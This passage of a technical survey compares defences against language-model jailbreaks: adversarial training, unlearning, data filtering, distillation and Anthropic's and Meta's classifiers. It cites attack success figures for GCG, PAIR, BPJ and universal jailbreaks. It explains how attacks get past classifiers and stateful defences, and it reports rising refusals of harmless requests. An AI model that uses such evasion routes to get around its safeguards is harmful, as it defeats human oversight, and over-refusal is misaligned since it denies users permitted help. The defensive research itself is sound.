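| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

CAT, LAT and MixAT would have looked strong if they had been tested only on the four older attacks. In 2025, at least one attack succeeded on 15% of requests against MixAT with GCG, but the new attack succeeded on 77%. The studies used different requests and judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the other columns suggest that the new attack explains most of the difference. The diffusion attack succeeded 92% of the time against circuit breakers, a related defence.

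Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues distinguish two sources of error. The inner search may miss the worst change to a training prompt, or the training prompts may not cover the ways people could ask. CAT deals mainly with the search error, so it stops Best-of-N but not the diffusion attack. Training on diffusion prompts without an inner search has the opposite result. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), trains on diffusion prompts and perturbs their embeddings. It was the only method to do fairly well against all five attacks.

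Better coverage also takes computation. The researchers generated 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful requests, ran all 100,000 on the target model, and kept the 16 most effective for each request. In a separate experiment, increasing the number of training prompts per request from 1 to 16 reduced the diffusion attack's success rate from 54% to 22%. Training on the 16 most effective prompts stopped 78% of attacks, compared with 39% for the 16 least effective, when both models complied equally often with harmless requests.

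DAT's result is weaker evidence of generalisation than it appears in the comparison. Unlike the other defences, DAT had trained on prompts from the same kind of generator as the diffusion attack, although for different requests, and the attack still succeeded 32% of the time. The paper also proves that DAT's training loss approximates the loss on real prompts if the generated prompts are similar enough to them. However, that loss is an average over natural prompts, each with its worst embedding change, so the proof does not limit the success of an attacker who searches for an unusual prompt.

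All of these methods also made the models more likely to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues' test, compliance with such requests fell from 66% to 46% with both CAT and DAT. *MixAT* reports a larger drop, from 98% to 40%, with its own method on the same model. These requests are deliberately difficult, so the models would refuse a smaller share of harmless requests in ordinary use. On 40 simpler harmless requests, the MixAT model complied with 85%, down from 100% before training.

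## Unlearning harmful content

Unlearning tries to remove a model's ability to produce harmful answers, so that the form of the attack no longer matters, whereas adversarial training teaches the model to refuse more attacks. In tests, a few hours of unlearning stopped many attacks that the developers had left out of training. However, most unlearning methods seem to suppress harmful knowledge rather than delete it, and the more thorough alternatives can take nearly as much computation as retraining the model.

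### A typical objective

Two jailbreaks for the same harmful request can look completely different, but the answers they are designed to elicit are similar. Developers can therefore build a defence around the answers, which requires assumptions about harmful content instead of about attacks.

Safe Unlearning, a method from Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, has a typical objective. Training minimises

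L = *a* × L_forget + *b* × L_refuse + L_retain,

where *a* and *b* set how much the first two terms count. Each term needs its own data, and a forward and backward pass over those data:

- L_forget falls as harmful answers become less likely. It needs harmful requests paired with harmful answers, which developers can get from a model without safety training.
- L_refuse falls as refusals of the same requests become more likely. It needs a written refusal for each request.
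- L_retain falls as the model gets better at reproducing helpful answers. It needs ordinary conversations.

Without the refusal term, the models answered harmful requests with meaningless repetition. Without the retention term, one model's score on a test of conversational ability fell from 6.78 to 3.23.

The simplest forgetting term is the log-probability of the harmful answer, log P. Reducing it is known as gradient ascent, because it raises the usual training loss on that answer. But log P has no lower limit, so training keeps pushing it down long after the answer has become unlikely, which can damage the rest of the model. The forgetting term in Safe Unlearning simplifies to

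L_forget = log(1 + (P / P₀)^*β*),

where P₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of the original model gives the same answer, and *β* controls how quickly the pressure fades. With *β* = 1, the term starts at 0.69. Once the answer is 100 times less likely than before, the term is about 0.01, and making the answer even less likely gains almost nothing.

### Which methods train on attacks

*Eraser* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) uses gradient ascent but stops it once the harmful answers are unlikely enough. To protect related knowledge, the researchers listed the things mentioned in the harmful answers, such as chemicals, and trained the model to answer ordinary questions about them as it had before. Eraser imitates jailbreaks by adding random text before and after each harmful request, rather than using real ones. On Llama 2, Eraser reduced the success rate of one handwritten jailbreak from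 19.6% to 0.6%. Without the random text the rate was 3.8%, so unlearning provided most of the protection.

Eraser also worked against an attack that rewrites requests as persuasive arguments. The attack succeeded on 67% of requests against the original model, 56% against a model trained with CAT, the embedding-based form of adversarial training, and 9% against Eraser. However, the test used the same 520 requests that Eraser was trained on. Eraser did about as well on 417 new requests, but they covered the same topics. The results are good evidence that Eraser generalises to new attacks, but weak evidence that it generalises to new subjects.

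RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) changes activations instead of answers. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it under the name CUT. Its training data contain neither attacks nor harmful requests, only scientific papers and computer-security documents that contain hazardous knowledge. In the version that Zhang and colleagues tested, the two terms are

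L_forget = ‖*h*_new − *c* × *u*‖² and L_retain = ‖*h*_new − *h*_old‖²,

where *h*_old and *h*_new are a layer's activations before and after training, *u* is a random direction and *c* sets its size. The first term replaces the activations on hazardous text with noise, which later layers cannot use. The second keeps the activations on ordinary text as they were.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, developed circuit breakers from RMU. Their forgetting term is

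L_forget = max(0, cos(*h*_old, *h*_new)),

which reaches zero when the new activations on harmful text are at right angles to the old ones. If a jailbreak gets past the model's refusal training and a harmful answer starts to form, the altered activations interrupt it, often by turning the rest into nonsense.

| Method | What the model should forget | What preserves ordinary ability | Attack material in training |
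|---|---|---|---|
| Eraser | Answers to 520 harmful requests | Questions about things mentioned in those answers | Random text around each request |
| Safe Unlearning | Answers to 100 harmful requests | 1,000 ordinary conversations | None |
| RMU | Documents with hazardous knowledge | Wikipedia text | None |
| Circuit breakers | Generated harmful requests and answers | Ordinary conversations, and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | Some harmful answers with the request removed |

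The last entry helps explain why researchers classify circuit breakers in different ways. Zhang and colleagues count them as unlearning because they make harmful answers much less likely. Other researchers group them with training on attacks. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues tested them alongside adversarial training methods, and *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) combined them with latent adversarial training, which also works on hidden activations. A training example that contains a harmful answer without its request puts the model in roughly the state that a successful jailbreak would produce, so the example partly stands in for an attack.

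Unlearning is probably the better description, because the training uses no jailbreak prompts and doesn't search for attacks. Zou and colleagues call their method attack-agnostic for similar reasons. But they chose its training settings by testing on static attacks, so the finished defence still depended somewhat on attack samples.

### Results on unseen questions and attacks

To test Safe Unlearning on new requests and new attacks, Zhang and colleagues randomly split 200 harmful requests from *HarmBench* into 100 for training and 100 for testing, and used no jailbreaks in training. The table shows attack success rates on the 100 unseen requests for Llama 3.1-8B, a 2024 model. Prefilling sets the first words of the model's answer. The last column shows the model's refusal rate on 250 harmless requests chosen to resemble harmful ones.

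| Training | No attack | Handwritten | AutoDAN | GCG | PAIR | Prefilling | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25% | 68% | 91% | 73% | 80% | 87% | 4% |
| Refusals only | 17% | 54% | 78% | 68% | 69% | 88% | 4% |
| RMU | 0% | 1% | 11% | 8% | 9% | 0% | 12% |
| Circuit breakers | 0% | 4% | 4% | 3% | 7% | 0% | 5% |
| Safe Unlearning | 0% | 1% | 1% | 4% | 15% | 0% | 30% |

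Safe Unlearning did almost as well on these requests as on the ones used in training, where GCG also succeeded 4% of the time and PAIR 14%. The results were similar on three Qwen2.5 models from 2024 with 3, 14 and 32 billion weights. On these models, GCG succeeded for 1% to 5% of unseen requests, compared with at least 53% without a defence.

Comparing Safe Unlearning with the undefended model somewhat overstates the benefit of unlearning. Zhang and colleagues had trained the undefended model on the same ordinary conversations to make the comparison fair, but this may have weakened its existing safety training. Comparing Safe Unlearning with refusal training avoids this problem, and the gap is still very large.

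Refusal training also left harmful answers almost as likely as before. On the unseen requests, the perplexity of harmful answers was 1.71 without a defence, 1.74 after refusal training and about 590,000 after Safe Unlearning. This is direct evidence that unlearning reduced the model's ability to produce them, at least in its normal state.

### Why unlearning spreads to related answers

Training a model to forget 100 harmful answers also suppresses harmful answers that were not in the training data. Zhang and colleagues call this the ripple effect, and the training would not be much use without it. They suggest that it happens because harmful answers have a lot in common.

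When the researchers plotted the model's activations, plain harmful requests formed one cluster, but adding different jailbreaks moved them into separate clusters. This may be why a model trained to refuse the plain requests does not recognise the jailbreaks. The model's representations of harmful answers stayed close together, so changing how it handles some of these answers also affects similar ones.

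Harmful answers also share steps and phrases. For example, answers about different crimes included using a false identity, so unlearning that step in one answer made it less likely in another. The model became less likely to begin a harmful answer with a general phrase such as "Here are some", but when it answered a harmless question about business etiquette, the probability of "Here" fell only from 93.4% to 92.8%.

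That last result suggests that the model had learned to suppress a category of answers rather than simply lost facts. When Zhang and colleagues asked 100 harmless questions that drew on similar knowledge, Llama 3.1 gave useful answers to 97. Retaining this knowledge is good for users, but it also means that low attack success rates do not prove that the harmful knowledge has gone.

The ripple effect was limited when Zou and colleagues trained circuit breakers on one category of harm at a time. Protection was strong within that category, but protection against other categories depended on how closely they were related to it. Training on broad categories, such as illegal activities, protected against more kinds of harm than training on narrow ones, such as cybercrime. Developers therefore still need training examples that cover the main subjects they are worried about.

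### Open-ended requests

PAIR was the most successful attack on Safe Unlearning, working 15% of the time on Llama 3.1 and 26% of the time on a 2024 version of Mistral 7B. Many of the failures involved open-ended requests, such as one for a persuasive article denying a historical atrocity. Zhang and colleagues explain that instructions for making a particular weapon always draw on much the same knowledge, whereas a misleading article could use many arguments. A model that unlearns a few such articles can therefore still write many others.

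They then ran GCG against Safe Unlearning on 240 requests from a wider range of risk categories and found two more weak points. One was requests with implicit harm. For example, a model asked to sort people's profiles by nationality may produce a discriminatory result without using any specifically harmful knowledge. The other was requests whose harm depended on context or policy, such as those involving equipment with both ordinary and dangerous uses.

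These failures arise because unlearning tries to prevent harmful output by removing the ability to produce it. A model that can write a persuasive article about anything has most of the skills it needs to write a harmful one, and removing those skills would make it much less useful. Unlearning is therefore better suited to removing specialised technical knowledge than to preventing harms that rely on ordinary skills.

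### What unlearning costs

Zhang and colleagues report that each defence took about two hours to train on three A100 graphics processors, or six GPU-hours, which would cost about $9 at the hourly price implied by the estimates in *MixAT*. Six GPU-hours is about half of what CAT needed on a model of similar size, and a twentieth of what R2D2 needed, partly because unlearning does not have to search for attacks. Circuit breakers took less compute still, as Zou and colleagues trained them with 150 updates in 20 minutes on a single A100.

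All four methods compare the model with its original version during training, which adds forward passes but no backward passes. Keeping a frozen copy of a model with 8 billion weights takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Developers can avoid this by saving the original model's outputs in advance. They can also train small added matrices and leave the original weights unchanged, so that one stored copy of those weights is enough for both models. RMU saves memory by updating only three layers.

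Whether RMU counts as computationally intensive depends on what it is compared with. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) describes it as computationally intensive because it must compute gradients over both the hazardous and the ordinary text. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes RMU as an example of an efficient and scalable approach.

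Preparing and testing the data can cost far more than the computation. Li and colleagues spent over $200,000 on WMDP, a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions that measures hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. Experts wrote the questions, and at least two other experts checked each one. But other developers can now use the same questions.

Unlearning requires extra computation only during training, whereas a guardrail adds computation to every query. In Lu and colleagues' test, Llama 2 took 6.5 seconds per answer after unlearning with Eraser and 6.7 seconds without it. With a defence that repeatedly deletes parts of the prompt, it took 11.5 seconds. Developers have to repeat the unlearning for each new version of the model, but they can reuse the data.

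Unlearning can also remove useful knowledge. On Zephyr-7B, a model from 2023, RMU reduced accuracy on the biology questions in WMDP from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on MMLU fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but the model lost much of its introductory knowledge of virology and computer security. Because defenders need such knowledge too, Li and colleagues suggest giving approved users, such as virologists, access to the original model.

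Safe Unlearning's main side effect was excessive refusal. Llama 3.1 refused 30% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, up from 4% before unlearning. Mistral refused only 7%, so the effect varies between models. Zhang and colleagues expect that adding such requests to the ordinary training data would reduce these refusals considerably.

A small loss of ability can also look like a successful defence. Lu and colleagues showed this by making Llama 2 unlearn random tokens, with no training terms to preserve its abilities or refusals. The handwritten jailbreak's success rate fell from 19.6% to 5.4%, while average accuracy on seven ability tests fell from 63.6% to 61.7%. Adding those terms restored accuracy, but the jailbreak's success rate rose to 19.0%. When real harmful answers replaced the random tokens, Eraser kept accuracy at 63.8% and the success rate at 0.6%, so its protection did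 not come from general damage to the model.

### Bringing attacks back

Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *JPU*, investigated why some jailbreaks still work after unlearning. In a model treated with Eraser, they found that successful jailbreaks relied on different parameters in the middle layers from those used by plain harmful requests. Eraser had changed the route taken by the plain requests but left others open. Their method, jailbreak path unlearning (JPU), repeats four steps:

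1. Take jailbreaks from a pool that starts with about 200.
2. Keep those that the model does not reliably refuse, and create variations of them.
3. Use gradients to find the connections that contribute most to a compliant answer but little to ordinary ones.
4. Adjust those connections so that the model refuses, and train on ordinary text to preserve its abilities.

JPU therefore reintroduces attack samples. Its objective is a min-max problem, as in adversarial training. It has no term that directly makes harmful answers less likely, so despite its name it resembles R2D2, which also kept a changing pool of attacks, more than it resembles Safe Unlearning. As with other adversarial training, updating the attacks during training worked better than using a fixed set.

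The researchers compared JPU with earlier methods on about 70,000 jailbreaks. The table shows attack success rates on one model from 2023 and one from 2024.

| Defence | Llama 2-7B | Llama 3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 16.4% |
| Eraser | 14.8% | 15.9% |
| Safe Unlearning | 13.5% | 15.7% |
| Circuit breakers | 11.2% | 14.8% |
| JPU | 4.4% | 12.2% |

JPU did best on both models, but the test favoured it. Its pool included material from five of the six attack methods in the test, and the pool and the test drew on the same small set of harmful requests. Even so, its advantage on Llama 3 was modest.

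The results for the other methods may matter more. Safe Unlearning stopped hardly any of the attacks on Llama 3, although Zhang and colleagues had found that it stopped nearly all of them on a similar model. The two studies used different attacks, with very different success rates before unlearning, so it is hard to tell why the results differ. But the protection is evidently less general than Zhang and colleagues' results suggest.

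### Suppressed knowledge can return

Early tests suggested that unlearning could remove knowledge completely. In 2024, Li and colleagues found that simple classifiers could recover almost none of the forgotten answers from a model's activations. The GCG attack also failed to extract the knowledge after 2,500 steps, though it had succeeded on the original model in fewer than 50. However, they tested GCG on only one prompt from each of two subjects.

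O'Brien and colleagues later reported that a few hundred steps or fewer of further training can consistently undo existing safeguards of this type. If the knowledge had been removed, the model would have needed much more training to relearn it.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that a model can retain knowledge that its behaviour doesn't reveal. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they later trained both on Korean, the originally bilingual model learned it much faster. They found the same pattern with arithmetic. Training a model to match the outputs of one that never had the knowledge is therefore not enough to remove it.

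Retraining a model is not a jailbreak, and an attacker who can only send prompts cannot do it, so this weakness is most serious for open-weight models, which anyone can modify. It still matters for closed models, because an unfamiliar prompt may reach knowledge that remains in the weights. JPU's analysis of Eraser suggests that some jailbreaks reach it. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) broke circuit breakers every time by attacking the model's embeddings.

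### Filtering the data or distilling the model

Developers can avoid the problem by never teaching the model the harmful knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by removing text about dangerous biology from the training data. They first searched every document for suspicious terms, then used a small classifier to check the roughly 8% that contained several. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed all those documents. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the filtered text.

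The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the removed subject, more than ten times what earlier methods could withstand, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated ability. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 H100 processors, or roughly 2,900 GPU-hours. That is far more computation than unlearning takes, but less than 1% of what is needed to train the model.

This low percentage applies only if developers filter the data before training. To remove knowledge from an existing model, they would have to train a new one, in this case on 550 billion tokens, and do so again for every newly discovered danger. Safe Unlearning processes at most about 7 million tokens, judging by its dataset size and the length limit on each example.

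Distillation can reduce this cost. A developer first applies unlearning, then trains a fresh model to imitate the result. Lee and colleagues found that the new model picks up the abilities the unlearned model displays, but not the knowledge hidden in its weights. In a cheaper version called UNDO, the new model starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned one:

new weights = (1 − *α*) × unlearned weights + *α* × *β* × random noise.

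Here *β* sets the strength of the noise, and *α* controls how much of the original model is kept. A higher *α* makes the knowledge harder to recover but means more training is needed to repair the model's other abilities. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant to relearning as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% of the computation needed to train that model, and the developers had to label only 0.01% of the training data.

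Those results come from small models and artificial tasks. On Gemma 2-2B, a model from 2024, UNDO made hazardous knowledge harder to recover but lowered the MMLU score by 4.9% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think too little distillation was the cause, since they used text amounting to only 0.015% of the original training data. Many developers already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, so applying unlearning first would add little to their costs.

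O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on data filtered to remove dangerous information could still use that information when it was given in the prompt, for instance by a search tool. Circuit breakers gave some protection against this, so they work well alongside data filtering. But none of the defences they tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

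## Classifiers trained on rules about content

Like unlearning, a content classifier targets harmful content instead of attacks, but it works as a guardrail that blocks prompts and answers on forbidden subjects. Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on data generated from written rules about content, although the training also uses knowledge of attacks. The first version, from 2025, added an estimated 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model, while its 2026 successor adds about 1%.

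### Learning from collected attacks

Some classifiers look for attacks instead of forbidden content. Prompt Guard 2, which Meta released in 2025, labels each prompt as benign or malicious. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the model's training data include public collections of harmless prompts and attacks, synthetic attacks, and attacks that testers had used against earlier versions.

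Prompt Guard 2 flags prompts that explicitly try to override earlier instructions, whether or not they ask for anything harmful. A plain request for help with a weapon may pass because it doesn't try to override any instructions. Meta expects other safeguards, including the model's refusal training, to catch such requests.

A small model can do this narrow task. The larger version has 86 million parameters and takes 92 milliseconds to check 512 tokens on an A100 graphics processor, while the smaller version has 22 million and takes 19 milliseconds. Neither can process more than 512 tokens at once, so Meta recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and checking them in parallel. A prompt of 19,000 tokens would need 38 checks.

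Meta tested the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 on data from collections not used in training. It caught 97.5% of English jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%, while the original Prompt Guard caught only 21.2%, despite an AUROC of 0.987. Meta credits the improvement to a new training objective, which makes the classifier reliably give its highest scores to prompts that resemble known attacks. This should work well against attackers who reuse familiar methods, but Meta warns that others may develop attacks to avoid detection. Meta's guide for developers, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, also recommends further training on prompts from the application that the classifier will protect, so the defence may add training overhead as well as the small overhead of running it.

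### Turning rules into training data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started from a constitution, which is a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes explaining school chemistry. They turned these rules into training data in five steps:

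1. A language model without safety training writes requests that cover every category.
2. The model writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
3. Another model finds and removes any accidental refusals.
4. Data augmentation produces varied copies of the examples, for instance by translating them, paraphrasing them or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
5. The developers add ordinary harmless prompts and answers, collected from contractors.

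Developers can cover a new danger by editing the rules and repeating the process, without waiting for an attack. Including examples generated from the permitted list improved robustness by over 40%, probably because the classifiers learned more precisely where harmless content ends. The developers could then catch more attacks without blocking more harmless prompts.

The first system used two classifiers, one for prompts and one for answers. The answer classifier scored the answer after every token and stopped it if the score crossed a threshold, so users could start reading before the model had finished. The researchers trained this classifier to predict from each partial answer whether the complete one would be harmful. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreaks, 1.17% revealed harmful information before the system stopped them.

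### How knowledge of attacks gets back in

The rules describe content, but the classifiers trained on them also depend on information about attacks. This information probably comes mainly from data augmentation, which applies known jailbreak styles to the synthetic examples. Sharma and colleagues found that using more kinds of augmentation generally made the classifiers more robust.

Automated red-teaming is a smaller source of training data. A language model looks for a system's weaknesses by writing new attacks from descriptions of known ones. When the researchers trained on these attacks, they added a similar number of harmless questions about the same subjects, and the two together usually made up less than 2% of the training examples. They left both out of the system with the best-known results because the harmless questions were too similar to forbidden content and made the training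 data less reliable.

The prompt classifier also learns to block any attempt to set up coded communication with the model, even if the message is harmless. This rule is based on an assumption about the form of an attack rather than its subject. The researchers also used jailbreaks to set the thresholds, choosing the values that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on false positives.

To measure how much the classifiers depended on familiar styles, the researchers made 5,681 jailbreaks in styles absent from the augmentation, including some designed to get past classifiers. The answer classifier did better on these than on familiar styles. One reason is that the new styles changed the prompts, which this classifier does not read. The jailbreaks may also have damaged the answers in ways that made them look more suspicious. The prompt classifier did worse on unfamiliar styles, although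 the gap was smaller for larger classifiers. Reading answers therefore seems to reduce the dependence on attack styles more than writing rules does.

### What the first system achieved and cost

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. A programme offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to use one strategy to get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking the prototype, and none got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai, which made it far too strict to use.

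The improved system covered only chemical weapons. In a test of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, 86% succeeded against a later 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the classifiers, and 4.4% succeeded with them. Refusals on 5,000 ordinary conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this increase was not statistically significant.

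False positives were much more common on subjects close to the forbidden content. The classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, but 26% of those in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The classifiers can therefore seriously inconvenience chemists even when the average false positive rate across all users is low.

The 23.7% overhead is an estimate based on prices. The researchers sampled 1,000 exchanges, in which prompts averaged about 19,300 tokens and answers about 600. They compared the price of running the classifiers, which were versions of the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, with the price of running the guarded model. About 97% of the tokens the classifiers read came from prompts, so most of the overhead came from checking prompts. The percentage would probably be lower for a service with short prompts and long answers, because generating a token costs more than reading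 one. The estimate assumes efficient software and does not measure how much longer users wait.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week. The 339 participants who passed at least one of the eight questions spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The conditions favoured the attackers in some ways, since an automatic grader told them whether an answer counted and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week. Even so, the result shows that a guarded model can resist every attacker for several days and still be vulnerable to a universal jailbreak.

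### Reading the prompt and answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a systematic weakness in the two-classifier design. Some attacks produced answers that looked harmless without the prompt, and neither classifier checked the prompt and answer together. Attacks that disguise requests or answers also tend to make the model less capable. Of two attacks whose disguised answers did not depend on the prompt in this way, one lowered Claude Opus 4's score on the hardest part of GPQA from 74% to 49%, and the other lowered it to 32%. But the difference between the two suggests that attackers could find others that reduce the model's capability less.

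The researchers therefore replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then the answer as the model writes it. The classifier stores its earlier calculations so that it doesn't reread the whole prompt for every new piece of the answer. This design roughly halved the rate at which red-teamers found serious vulnerabilities. It also used 1.5 times as much computation as the old pair, because a Haiku-sized model now checked the answers instead of a smaller one.

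### Sending only suspicious traffic to the expensive classifier

To reduce this cost, Cunningham and colleagues used a cascade. A cheap classifier checks everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one. The average cost per exchange is

*c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂,

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of the first and second classifiers, and *e* is the share of traffic that the first one escalates.

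In the two-stage system, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. If the second uses 1 unit, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, about 77% of it from the first stage. The complete system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Screening accounts for a factor of about two, and newer models and more efficient software account for the rest.

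The first stage can tolerate many false alarms, because escalating a harmless prompt uses extra computation but does not cause a refusal. Missing an attack is more serious, because the second classifier never checks it. The researchers therefore set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal red-team data. Although the classifiers were trained on rules, the developers again used collected attacks to configure them.

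### Probes on activations already computed

Since the first stage now accounted for most of the cost, the researchers replaced it with a linear probe. A probe is a small classifier that reads the guarded model's activations, so its only extra work is turning them into a score:

*p*(harmful) = σ(*W* · *a* + *b*).

*a* is the list of activations for a token, *W* contains one learned weight for each activation, *b* is a learned constant, and σ converts the result to a probability. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from 2025, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

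Training a probe to judge an unfinished answer is difficult because each label applies to the complete exchange. Many harmful exchanges begin harmlessly, and a probe that learned to give those openings high scores would also flag ordinary conversations. The researchers dealt with this in two ways. They averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that one unusual token could not trigger the probe, and weighted the loss at each position *t* by

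*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ) / Σ exp(*z*ᵢ),

where *z*ₜ is the average score at that position, before its conversion to a probability, and the sum runs over all positions. If the average scores at three positions are −4, −4 and 3, the third gets 99.8% of the weight. In a harmful exchange, the probe can therefore give the opening a low score with almost no penalty, provided that it recognises the harmful part later. In a harmless exchange, a high score anywhere brings a large penalty.

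On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe did almost as well as a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe and the classifier made different mistakes, so combining them stopped more attacks than combining two separate classifiers. But these attacks were static. The test used only attacks from red-teamers whose work was not in the classifiers' training data, which implies that other red-teamers' attacks were.

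In the final system, the probe screens every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to a classifier based on Haiku 4.5. The system then bases its decision on both scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. During a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges.

| System | Cost, with the old design at 100 | Ordinary traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries |
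|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 |

The final system used about one-eighth as much compute as the two-stage system and less than one-fortieth as much as the exchange classifier. The second classifier accounts for nearly all of the remaining compute. In the two-stage system, it checked 10% of traffic and used about 6.4 of the 27.8 units of compute (23%). At that rate, checking 5.5% of traffic would take 3.5 units, the same as the reported total for the final system.

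Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the computational overhead at roughly 1% if the system guards Claude Opus 4.0. The percentage would be higher for a model that needs less computation, because the classifiers would still need about the same amount.

Anthropic also describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system, using the increase of 0.38 percentage points in the earlier sample of 5,000 conversations as the baseline. The researchers' own version of the old design refused only 0.073% of live traffic, so the more direct comparison is a drop of about a third. The exchange classifier and the two-stage system both refused slightly less traffic than the final system.

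### What 1,700 hours without a universal jailbreak shows

Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it answers more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The rate of these vulnerabilities fell from 0.0187 per thousand queries with the old design to 0.0051 with the final system, but both rates are based on very few successes. At the old rate, testers would expect to find about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, with a 12% chance of finding at most one. The improvement over the old design is plausible but uncertain, and the data cannot show that the final system is more robust than the two before it.

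There is better evidence that reading the prompt and answer together helps. The three systems that do so had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. But the researchers changed some questions, the rewards and the guarded model between systems, and gave later participants sample questions and grading criteria.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The top reward was $35,000, so this is good evidence that breaking the system takes more than casual effort, but it is much weaker evidence that no universal jailbreak exists. If success were equally likely in every hour, finding none would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with an average of one success every 580 hours.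 The first prototype also withstood more testing than this before participants in the public demonstration broke a related system.

In the reward programme, no single jailbreak got the two-stage system to answer all the questions in the detail an unguarded model would give. But *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for this system, using substantial effort and automated tools. The tests of the final system followed the programme's methods, so they do not rule out universal jailbreaks for that system too.

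An attack that got answers to only a few of the test questions would not count as universal, but it might be enough for someone who needed just one piece of information. The questions also all concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so the results may not apply to areas such as computer security, where harmful and legitimate requests look more alike.

### Comparing queries from different users

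Most classifiers are stateless, meaning they judge each query or conversation separately, so an attacker can keep altering a prompt until it gets through. A stateful classifier uses earlier queries to help judge the new one. It has to compare queries from all users, because an attacker can spread these attempts over many accounts.

Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, tested a version that adds four steps to an ordinary classifier:

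1. Convert each query into an embedding, here a single list of numbers that represents the meaning of the whole query.
2. Add the query to the cluster with the most similar average embedding, or start a new cluster if none has a cosine similarity of at least 0.6.
3. When a cluster reaches five queries, have a second language model read a sample and decide whether together they look like an attack.
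4. If they do, block the cluster and every later query that falls into it.

The researchers tested two automated attacks whose only feedback was whether the defence had blocked each query. They used a version of PAIR, with up to 9,600 queries for each harmful request, and Boundary Point Jailbreaking (BPJ), with up to 250,000. According to Sabolić and colleagues, BPJ had already defeated classifiers that withstood human red-teamers. Adding the stateful defence reduced BPJ's success rate from 77% to 0% and PAIR's from 80% to 9%.

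These figures measure how often an attack got past the defence. The researchers did not check whether a model would then have given a harmful answer. The ordinary classifier was a general-purpose model following instructions, so its 77% and 80% may not apply to classifiers trained for the task. The runs also contained no harmless traffic, so every cluster consisted entirely of attack queries.

Stateful classifiers assume that the search for a jailbreak is repetitive, but make no assumption about the wording of a successful one. BPJ and PAIR normally make many small changes to the same prompt, so their queries fall into a few clusters. Attacks adapted to the stateful defence reached success rates of up to 100%. The assumption also fails for an attacker who develops a jailbreak on another system and needs only one query to use it.

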